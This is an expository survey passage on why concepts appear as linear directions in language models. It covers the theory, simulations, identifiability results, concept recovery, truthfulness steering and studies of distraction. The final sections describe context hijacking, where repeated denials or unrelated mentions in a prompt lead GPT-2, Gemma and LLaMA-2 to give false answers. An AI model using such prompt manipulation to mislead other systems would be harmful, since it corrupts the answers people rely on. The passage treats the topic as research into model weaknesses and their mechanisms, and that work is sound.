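In LLaMA-2, the language model Jiang and colleagues studied, concept differences for unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular. To explain this, they consider two concepts that are separated in the graph, such as gender and royalty. The odds of "king" over "queen" are the same whether a context fixes royalty or leaves it open. The difference between the "king" and "queen" vectors therefore has the same inner product with both context vectors, so it is perpendicular to the difference between those context vectors. If each concept's context difference is also aligned with its token difference, the concept differences for gender and royalty are perpendicular.

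The first step holds even if the concepts are related. In this model a token determines the value of every concept. So if a context x allows royalty and doesn't fix gender, p(king | x) is the overall probability of "king" divided by the probability of whatever x fixes. The divisor is the same for "queen", so the odds of "king" against "queen" are the same after every such context, however strongly the two concepts depend on each other. This may be why Jiang and colleagues saw near-perpendicular concepts in their simulations regardless of the graph. They suggested a different reason, that the vectors for different concepts grow long while their inner products stay small.

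### From simulations to LLaMA-2

In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random causal graphs and random probabilities, drew combinations of concepts, and hid some of the values. They then trained a model to predict the full combination from the remaining values. The model had only two lookup tables, one for context vectors and one for token vectors. They measured the average cosine similarity between vector differences that belonged to the same concept.

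| Simulation | Token with token | Context with context | Token with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, limited contexts | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

In all runs with three to seven concepts and complete data, the averages were between 0.97 and 0.997. Linear structure also persisted with a different optimiser and with moderately fewer dimensions.

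The last two rows are closer to real language, where most combinations of concepts have no word. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, enough to give every combination of 14 yes/no concepts its own token, but 15 concepts would need 32,768. Jiang and colleagues tested it with 27. When combinations are missing, the results stay fairly good for the token vectors but not for the context vectors. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the cause is either too little training or the additional zero probabilities.

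The theory's most distinctive prediction for LLaMA-2-7B is that context differences align with token differences for the same concept. To test this, the team used book sentences and their translations in four language pairs as contexts, and word pairs for 27 concepts, such as singular and plural or French and Spanish, as tokens. The average French–Spanish context difference aligned better with the matching token difference, and with those of related language pairs, than with those of unrelated concepts.

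They also used Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ in a word or two, such as a truck passing a bus because it was going "so fast" or "so slow". The average cosine between context and token differences was 0.042 when they matched and 0.011 when they didn't. Two random directions in LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the alignment is real on average but tiny. The best individual matches with the 27 concepts were stronger, such as a similarity of 0.309 between a "wide"/"narrow" sentence pair and the small-to-big concept, but these were the highest scores among many comparisons.

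Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of language. They add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension, in which case a cosine is the wrong measure. They still say that the partial alignment strongly validates their theory. The alignment is in the predicted direction, but a cosine of 0.042 is limited evidence for a theorem in which the cosine approaches 1 in the limit. The perpendicular concepts are even weaker evidence because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues point out, random concepts are also nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

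### What the data determine and what training adds

Next-token probabilities depend on context and token vectors only through their inner products. Multiplying the first coordinate of every context vector by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every token vector by ten would leave every prediction unchanged. Parallel concept differences would remain parallel, but the angles between different concepts would change, as would the angles between context and token vectors. A good fit to the data can therefore explain parallel differences, but perpendicular concepts and matching context and token directions need another explanation, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent.

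In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) identified the linear properties that all models with the same next-token probabilities must share, without making assumptions about hidden concepts. They show that, in the part of the space that affects predictions, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds for one pair stay proportional to those for the other in every context. This condition is more general than the matching that Jiang and colleagues assumed, because the odds need not be equal.

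Outside that part of the space, equivalent models can differ freely. If every context vector had a zero in its third coordinate, the third coordinates of the token vectors would have no effect on any prediction, and changing them could make parallel differences between token vectors no longer parallel. This can't happen if the context vectors and the token differences each span the whole space.

A second result, which gives the paper its title, is about whether a fixed affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector) takes the vector for any text to the vector for the same text followed by "Is the text written in English?", at least in the components that matter for the answer. Under conditions on which parts of the space are involved, either all equivalent models have such a map or none do.

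None of this explains why the property holds, and real models only approximate the distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues noticed, however, that plots of real models show parallel differences even without removing the part of the space that the data do not constrain. They suggest either that the vectors happen to span the whole space or that the architecture or training algorithm favours models that show them. An effect of the training algorithm would fit Jiang and colleagues' account.

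Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive linearity without relying on gradient descent. Their concepts can take more than two values, and a text need not reveal its concepts completely. They show that the context vector is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts c given the text x, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If two texts differ in only one yes/no concept, and each text makes its concepts nearly certain, the difference between their vectors lies along a direction that A assigns to that concept. Adding a multiple of this vector amounts to changing how probable the concept is.

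In this model, a text can give partial evidence about a concept, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' model it can do so only through other concepts. But the approximation requires that a text and its next token together nearly determine the concepts, and that the chosen tokens carry similar information about them. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a related result that requires the context alone to nearly determine the concepts, which excludes contexts like "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where gender is still open.

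Liu and colleagues tested their theory on the LLaMA-2 and Pythia families, and also checked it on LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1. They trained a linear classifier for each of the 27 concepts and compared its weights with the concept differences. Each classifier's weights lined up with the difference for its own concept and much less with the differences for other concepts. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since a classifier trained to separate two groups of vectors will usually point roughly from one group to the other anyway.

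### Frequency, depth and circles

A general argument for linearity should also account for the concepts that lack it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training text. For each of a set of factual relations, such as country and capital, they used eight examples to build one affine map from the model's internal vector for the subject to the vector that produces the answer. They scored the map by how often they could use it to change the model's answer to another one, for example from trumpet to guitar as the instrument Miles Davis played.

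The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together in the training text. They averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose earlier checkpoints were available, how early in training the pairs reached these counts did not matter. But OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation with 84% accuracy even though the map scored only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average, so a model can evidently answer correctly without storing the relation this way.

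The implicit-bias theory may explain this. Rare pairs receive few updates, so their differences may stay close to their random starting directions, as happens after short training times in the worked example. Merullo and colleagues did not test this by changing the frequencies and retraining. Their maps are also a looser kind of linearity than a single shared direction.

It is harder to explain why linear structure varies across layers. Jiang and colleagues' theorems cover only the context vector that the last layer produces, but Lee, Canby and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, linear classifiers and steering vectors worked best at layer 15. Several of the clearest exceptions to linearity come from the last layer. The survey lists the reason for this pattern as an open problem.

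The choice of concept matters as well. Researchers trained a small model on moves in the board game Othello and used linear classifiers to read the board from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers were 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate, at the fourth layer, at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. For this reason, Lee, Canby and colleagues want researchers to name the model, layer, concept and dataset whenever they claim linearity. Not all concepts are directions, and the weaker claim that some are is almost impossible to refute.

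Other 2026 papers study training dynamics and the statistics of language. *How are linear representations learned?* seeks exact solutions for how linear representations develop. *Structure Before Collapse* describes the semantic geometry of next-token prediction as transient, whereas Jiang and colleagues' theorems concern the end of training. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* emphasizes the text, as the log-odds argument does.

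Days of the week are among the best-known exceptions. According to the survey, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the direction from one day to the next turns by about 51 degrees at each step, so the change from Monday to Tuesday is not parallel to the change from Thursday to Friday. Jiang and colleagues' model could label the seven days with three yes/no concepts, but if each concept had its own direction, the days would sit at the corners of a box rather than in a circle.

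## Finding concepts, meanings and memories in a model's vectors

Even if many concepts are directions, a trained model doesn't come with labels for them. The vocabulary is one place to look for labels, because every word has a vector and some words help define others.

### Words that account for other words

"Eggplant" and "tomato" seem related mostly because both are vegetables. In *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023) looked for this pattern in the text vectors of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

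Partial orthogonality is a geometric version of conditional independence. In statistics, two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one gives us no information about the other. For vectors a and b and a set of vectors C, we subtract from a and b their projections onto the span of C (the space of all weighted sums of the vectors in C). If the remainders, called residuals, are perpendicular, then a and b are partially orthogonal given C.

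For example, let a = (1, 1, 0), b = (1, 0, 1) and c = (1, 0, 0). The cosine between a and b is 0.5. Projecting out c sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. If c stands for "vegetable", it accounts for everything a and b have in common.

Jiang and colleagues chose this definition because it obeys the basic rules of conditional independence. For instance, if a is independent of b given c, then b is independent of a given c. They argue that any sensible notion of independence between meanings should follow the same rules.

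A Markov boundary of a word is a minimal set of other words that, once projected out, leaves the word perpendicular to the rest of the vocabulary. Ideally, the boundary of "eggplant" would be "vegetable" and "purple". Of the word sets in the team's illustration, this pair left "eggplant" with the lowest average cosine similarity to the residuals of other words.

But a vocabulary has far more words than its vectors have dimensions, so a word usually has many Markov boundaries. Suppose the target is (1, 1) and the other words are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Any two of the others span the plane, so projecting them out leaves nothing of the target, and all three pairs are Markov boundaries. The team proved that every boundary of a word gives the same projection of that word, but the words that explain it can differ between boundaries, which is another failure of identifiability. The strict definition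 is also impractical, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a boundary would typically contain hundreds of words.

The generalized Markov boundary only requires the target's residual to have an average cosine of zero with the residuals of the other words. To find one, the algorithm draws random sets of words, projects out each set, and looks for words that stay similar to the target on average. It keeps the best K candidates and searches their subsets for the one with the lowest average cosine. For 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 49,815, this average fell from 0.345 with one candidate to 0.054 with five and 0.008 with ten.

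Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because positive and negative cosines cancel out. A word with a cosine of 0.9 to one word and −0.9 to another would also average zero. The evidence that the method finds meaning comes from other tests. One used Wu–Palmer similarity, which scores how close two words are in WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of meanings. For 300 common nouns, the average similarity between a noun and its ten nearest words rose from 0.343 before the random projections to 0.422 after them. For random words, it rose only from 0.223 to 0.245.

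In another test, projecting out a category's name reduced similarity among words in that category more than among words in other categories. The main exception was "food", whose removal also made beverages less similar to each other, perhaps because "food" can mean any nutrient. The generalized boundaries were also closer than random sets of words to the vector of a word's written description, though the word's nearest neighbours would have been a harder comparison.

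Jiang and colleagues also asked the reverse question, whether we can build vectors that match the dependencies among a given set of random variables. In an independence preserving embedding, each variable has a vector, and every partial orthogonality between the vectors corresponds to a true conditional independence. They proved that such an embedding always exists and showed how to construct one from a graph that links directly dependent variables. The inner products of the vectors are the entries of the inverse of I + εA, where A is the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and ε is a suitable small number.

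For three variables in a chain, X – Y – Z, with ε = 0.5, the recipe gives X and Z an inner product of 0.5. Each has an inner product of −1 with Y, whose squared length is 2. After projecting out Y, the inner product of X and Z is 0.5 − (−1)(−1)/2 = 0, which is correct because X and Z are independent given Y.

This takes one dimension per variable. A second theorem uses random projection to shrink the vectors while keeping them nearly orthogonal, but it is too loose to explain real models. For 49,815 words, boundaries of just one word and an error of 0.1, its formula requires more than 100 million dimensions. It is still unknown whether CLIP's vectors preserve the independences in its training data.

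### Filtering data to pin down a concept

The work on CLIP starts from vectors that a model has already learned. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (also titled *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*), Rajendran, Buchholz, Aragam and two colleagues (2024) asked when data determine a concept in the first place. Most methods for recovering a whole latent model need about one environment per latent variable, so the team tried to recover only the concepts of interest.

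They define a concept as a linear map on the latent space. The simplest kind, an atomic concept, is a single vector a, and its value for a data point with latent vector z is the inner product a·z. If a measures redness, all equally red objects lie on one flat slice of the latent space. A concept such as "small and dark red" combines two atomic concepts.

The data consist of a base dataset and several filtered ones. To collect pictures of red objects, for example, someone might start with pictures of all kinds of objects and keep those that look about red enough. Filtering for the value b multiplies the base density p(z) by a bell curve centred on a·z = b. Filtering is easier than intervening because nobody has to change how the objects came about, but it does not reveal the causal graph.

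Typically, n + 2 datasets are enough to learn n atomic concepts, whatever the dimension of the latent space. Learning five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space takes about seven datasets, while recovering the whole space takes roughly 1,000. For two concepts, the four datasets could look like this.

| Dataset | Filter |
|---|---|
| Base | none |
| 1 | redness near 0.9 |
| 2 | size near 0.2 |
| 3 | redness near 0.4 and size near 0.7 |

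The proof takes the ratio between the densities of a filtered dataset and the base dataset, which cancels the mixing function, as in the work on interventions. The logarithm of this ratio contains the value of each filtered concept and its square. Adding the logarithms for datasets 1 and 2 and subtracting the one for dataset 3 cancels the squares. This leaves a linear function of redness and size, with coefficients proportional to 0.9 − 0.4 and 0.2 − 0.7. If datasets 1 and 3 had the same level of redness, redness would cancel too and the argument would fail.

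In general, the theorem requires the mixing function to be one-to-one and differentiable, the concept vectors to be linearly independent, and the error in the filters to be Gaussian. The filters must also vary enough in what they select and at what levels. For any two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second. These conditions make the values of the concepts identifiable up to order, scale and shift, even if the researcher doesn't know which concepts each dataset filtered on.

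Rajendran and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to distinguish filtered samples from base samples. The network's last layer has the same form as the formula for the log ratio. On simulated data with two to four concepts, the learned values explained 94–99% of the variance in the true values, and their average correlation was 0.86–0.98. The largest test had eight latent variables and ten measurements, so the data were much simpler than photographs.

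A concept recovered in this way still has no name. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, treat naming as a separate step. They assume that an existing method has recovered the latent variables up to order and rescaling, then use a few labelled examples to match each variable to a human concept. In their linear version, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. But the guarantee requires the learned variables to be nearly uncorrelated, with correlations below about 0.07 in the simplest case. That is a severe restriction for variables in a causal graph, since causes usually correlate with their effects.

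### Steering towards the truth

Rajendran and colleagues also applied their framework to a language model, but they assumed that training had already produced linear concepts, so the experiment does not test their theorem. They studied truthfulness, building on an earlier method called inference-time intervention. That method gives a model true and false answers to the same questions and records the activity of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. It uses the average difference between the true and false cases as a steering vector, which it adds to the activations while the model answers new questions.

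The average works better than any single difference because the two answers in a pair differ in other ways besides truth. Suppose the first coordinate measures truth, and three pairs of answers give the differences (1, 3), (1, −2) and (1, −1). Adding any one of these would also change the second coordinate, but adding their average, (1, 0), changes only truth. The method depends on the incidental differences cancelling. If true answers tended to be longer, for instance, the steering vector would also push the model towards long answers. The team presents the argument as a heuristic and not a proof.

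Any weighted average of these differences would also move the model towards truth, so for each new question they gave more weight to pairs whose questions resemble it. Let dᵢ be the difference for the i-th pair, sᵢ a vector that summarises its question, and s the same kind of vector for the new one. The steering vector is then Ms, where the steering matrix M = Σ dᵢsᵢᵀ needs computing only once.

They tested this on LLaMA-7B with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common falsehoods. The KL divergence measures how far each method shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text.

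| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The steering matrix beat the earlier method by 0.7 percentage points, or about six questions, and the team reports no error bars. It also disturbed the model more, so the gain may come from stronger steering rather than a better direction. Comparing the methods at equal disturbance would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The experiment shows only that steering matrices can work about as well as steering vectors on one old model.

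*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a concept can need several dimensions. The team gave Llama-3-8B prompts with examples of a factual relation, and corrupted versions in which the examples no longer fitted together. They then copied part of the model's activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. Copying a subspace of 68–73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. Copying in the subspace from a different relation made the model answer according to that relation. But Tang and colleagues note that such a swap can steer a model through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

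Steering through individual attention heads looks less dependable. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) on prompts that contradict what a model has memorised. Some heads promoted the answer in the prompt and others promoted the memorised answer, but they could swap roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The combined effect of several interventions was also not simply the sum of their separate effects.

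### Recalling facts from clues

Words in a prompt can change a model's answer without anyone editing its activations. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". But Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, found that it completes the sentence with "Chicago" if a statement that the tower is not in Chicago comes first. They call this context hijacking. The same method worked on Gemma-2B. It took an extra sentence about the Chicago River to change the answer of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, and eight copies of the denial to change LLaMA-2-7B's.

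The team then ran larger tests with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 factual prompts that each come with a true and a false answer. They added to the prompts either an instruction such as "Do not think of Guam" or a true statement such as that the Eiffel Tower is not in Guam. In both cases, the models more often gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and the effect grew as the team repeated the added sentence up to five times. Even a related word had an effect. For example, mentioning "France" made "French" more likely. This measure compares only two answers, so a hijacked model might still have given a third answer a higher probability than either.

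These models are now several generations old, but the team's explanation is more general. The researchers suggest that a language model works partly like an associative memory, which retrieves an item from clues that resemble it. "Capital" and "France" are both clues to "Paris", though neither means "Paris".

To study this, they invented a task called latent concept association. As in the theory of linear representations, each token stands for a combination of yes/no concepts. They pick a hidden target token and fill the context with other tokens, favouring those that share most of the target's concepts. The probability of choosing a token is proportional to exp(−D/β), where D is the number of concepts on which it differs from the target and β controls how quickly the probability falls as D grows. Some of the context can also be random noise. The model must name the target, which can appear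 in the context only as noise.

A one-layer transformer can solve this in two steps. Attention first averages the vectors of the context tokens. If these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the average shows how often each token occurred. The value matrix, a table of learned weights, then turns this average into a score for each candidate. In the team's construction, the score is the share of context tokens that are the candidate's neighbours, meaning they differ from it in exactly one concept.

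With three concepts, β = 1, no noise and the target 000, a long context gives these scores.

| Candidate | With the value matrix | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 000 (target) | 0.71 | 0 |
| 001, 010 or 100 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 011, 101 or 110 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 111 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Without the value matrix, the model can only favour tokens that it has already seen, so the target scores zero. This example also shows how hijacking could happen. If tokens drawn for the target 111 replace more than half of the context, 111 scores highest. When the team mixed contexts like this, trained transformers increasingly predicted the false target.

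Their theorem states that, with at least three concepts and no noise, this construction can achieve any error rate above zero if the context is long enough. The guarantee requires a very long context, about 93,000 tokens for an error of 5% in the example. The proof leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so the exact figure should be higher, but the conclusion still holds.

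The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so the experiments matter more. The team trained transformers on the task, mostly with contexts of 64 to 256 tokens, then replaced the learned value matrix with the constructed one. This reduced accuracy much less than using a randomly constructed matrix did. Removing the value matrix's role before training hurt accuracy when contexts were short. When only some tokens carried clues, the trained models' attention concentrated on those tokens.

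When the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, the inner product of two different tokens' vectors fell roughly in proportion to the number of concepts on which the tokens differed. If this rule also held for a token paired with itself, changing a given concept would always move the vector in the same direction, so the representation would be exactly linear. In the trained models, each token's vector also had a component unique to that token, so the representation was only approximately linear.

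The task's main weakness is that it ignores word order and has nothing like the word "not". It can explain why a sentence that mentions Chicago pulls a model's answer towards Chicago, but not when the model will understand that the sentence is a denial.

### Distraction in newer models

Later studies show that distraction also affects models newer than GPT-2, though they suggest a wider set of causes. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B and other models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The increase could be 10- to 100-fold. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, and switching off 3–10% of the attention heads removed most of the effect. This looks more like copying than association, but copying alone can't explain why "France" makes "French" more likely.

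Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found signs of both in five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They put irrelevant sentences such as "Computers are useful" before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". A small group of heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence, then promoted its words and related ones. The correct answer lost support mainly because these heads took less information from the question. The one-layer transformer has a similar weakness. Its attention weights must sum to one, so weight on irrelevant tokens leaves less for the useful ones.

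Stopping about ten heads, roughly 1% of each model's total, from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful context.

Fouilhé and colleagues ran the closest later test of denials, comparing statements that a country's capital "is" a certain wrong city with statements that it "is not". Changing "is" to "is not" made little difference to Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model tested. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, it cut the share of cases where the model preferred the wrong city by 42 percentage points. So "not" had more effect on larger models, which a theory based only on clues would not predict. But Pythia dates from 2023, and the test included no prompts without an added statement, so it doesn't show how often the denial itself misleads.

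Telling a model to ignore a concept does not erase the concept from its vectors. Experiments in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) could still recover it, though less clearly than after a plain mention. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) traces failures of such instructions to a few attention heads that can override the model's earlier suppression of the concept.

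The wording of the question can matter even more than the distraction. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B false statements about countries' capitals. The model never favoured the true capital when they then used a question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when they replaced the question with a sentence beginning "Of course". A hijacking rate measured with one or two templates, as in 2024, may reflect the templates as much as the model.
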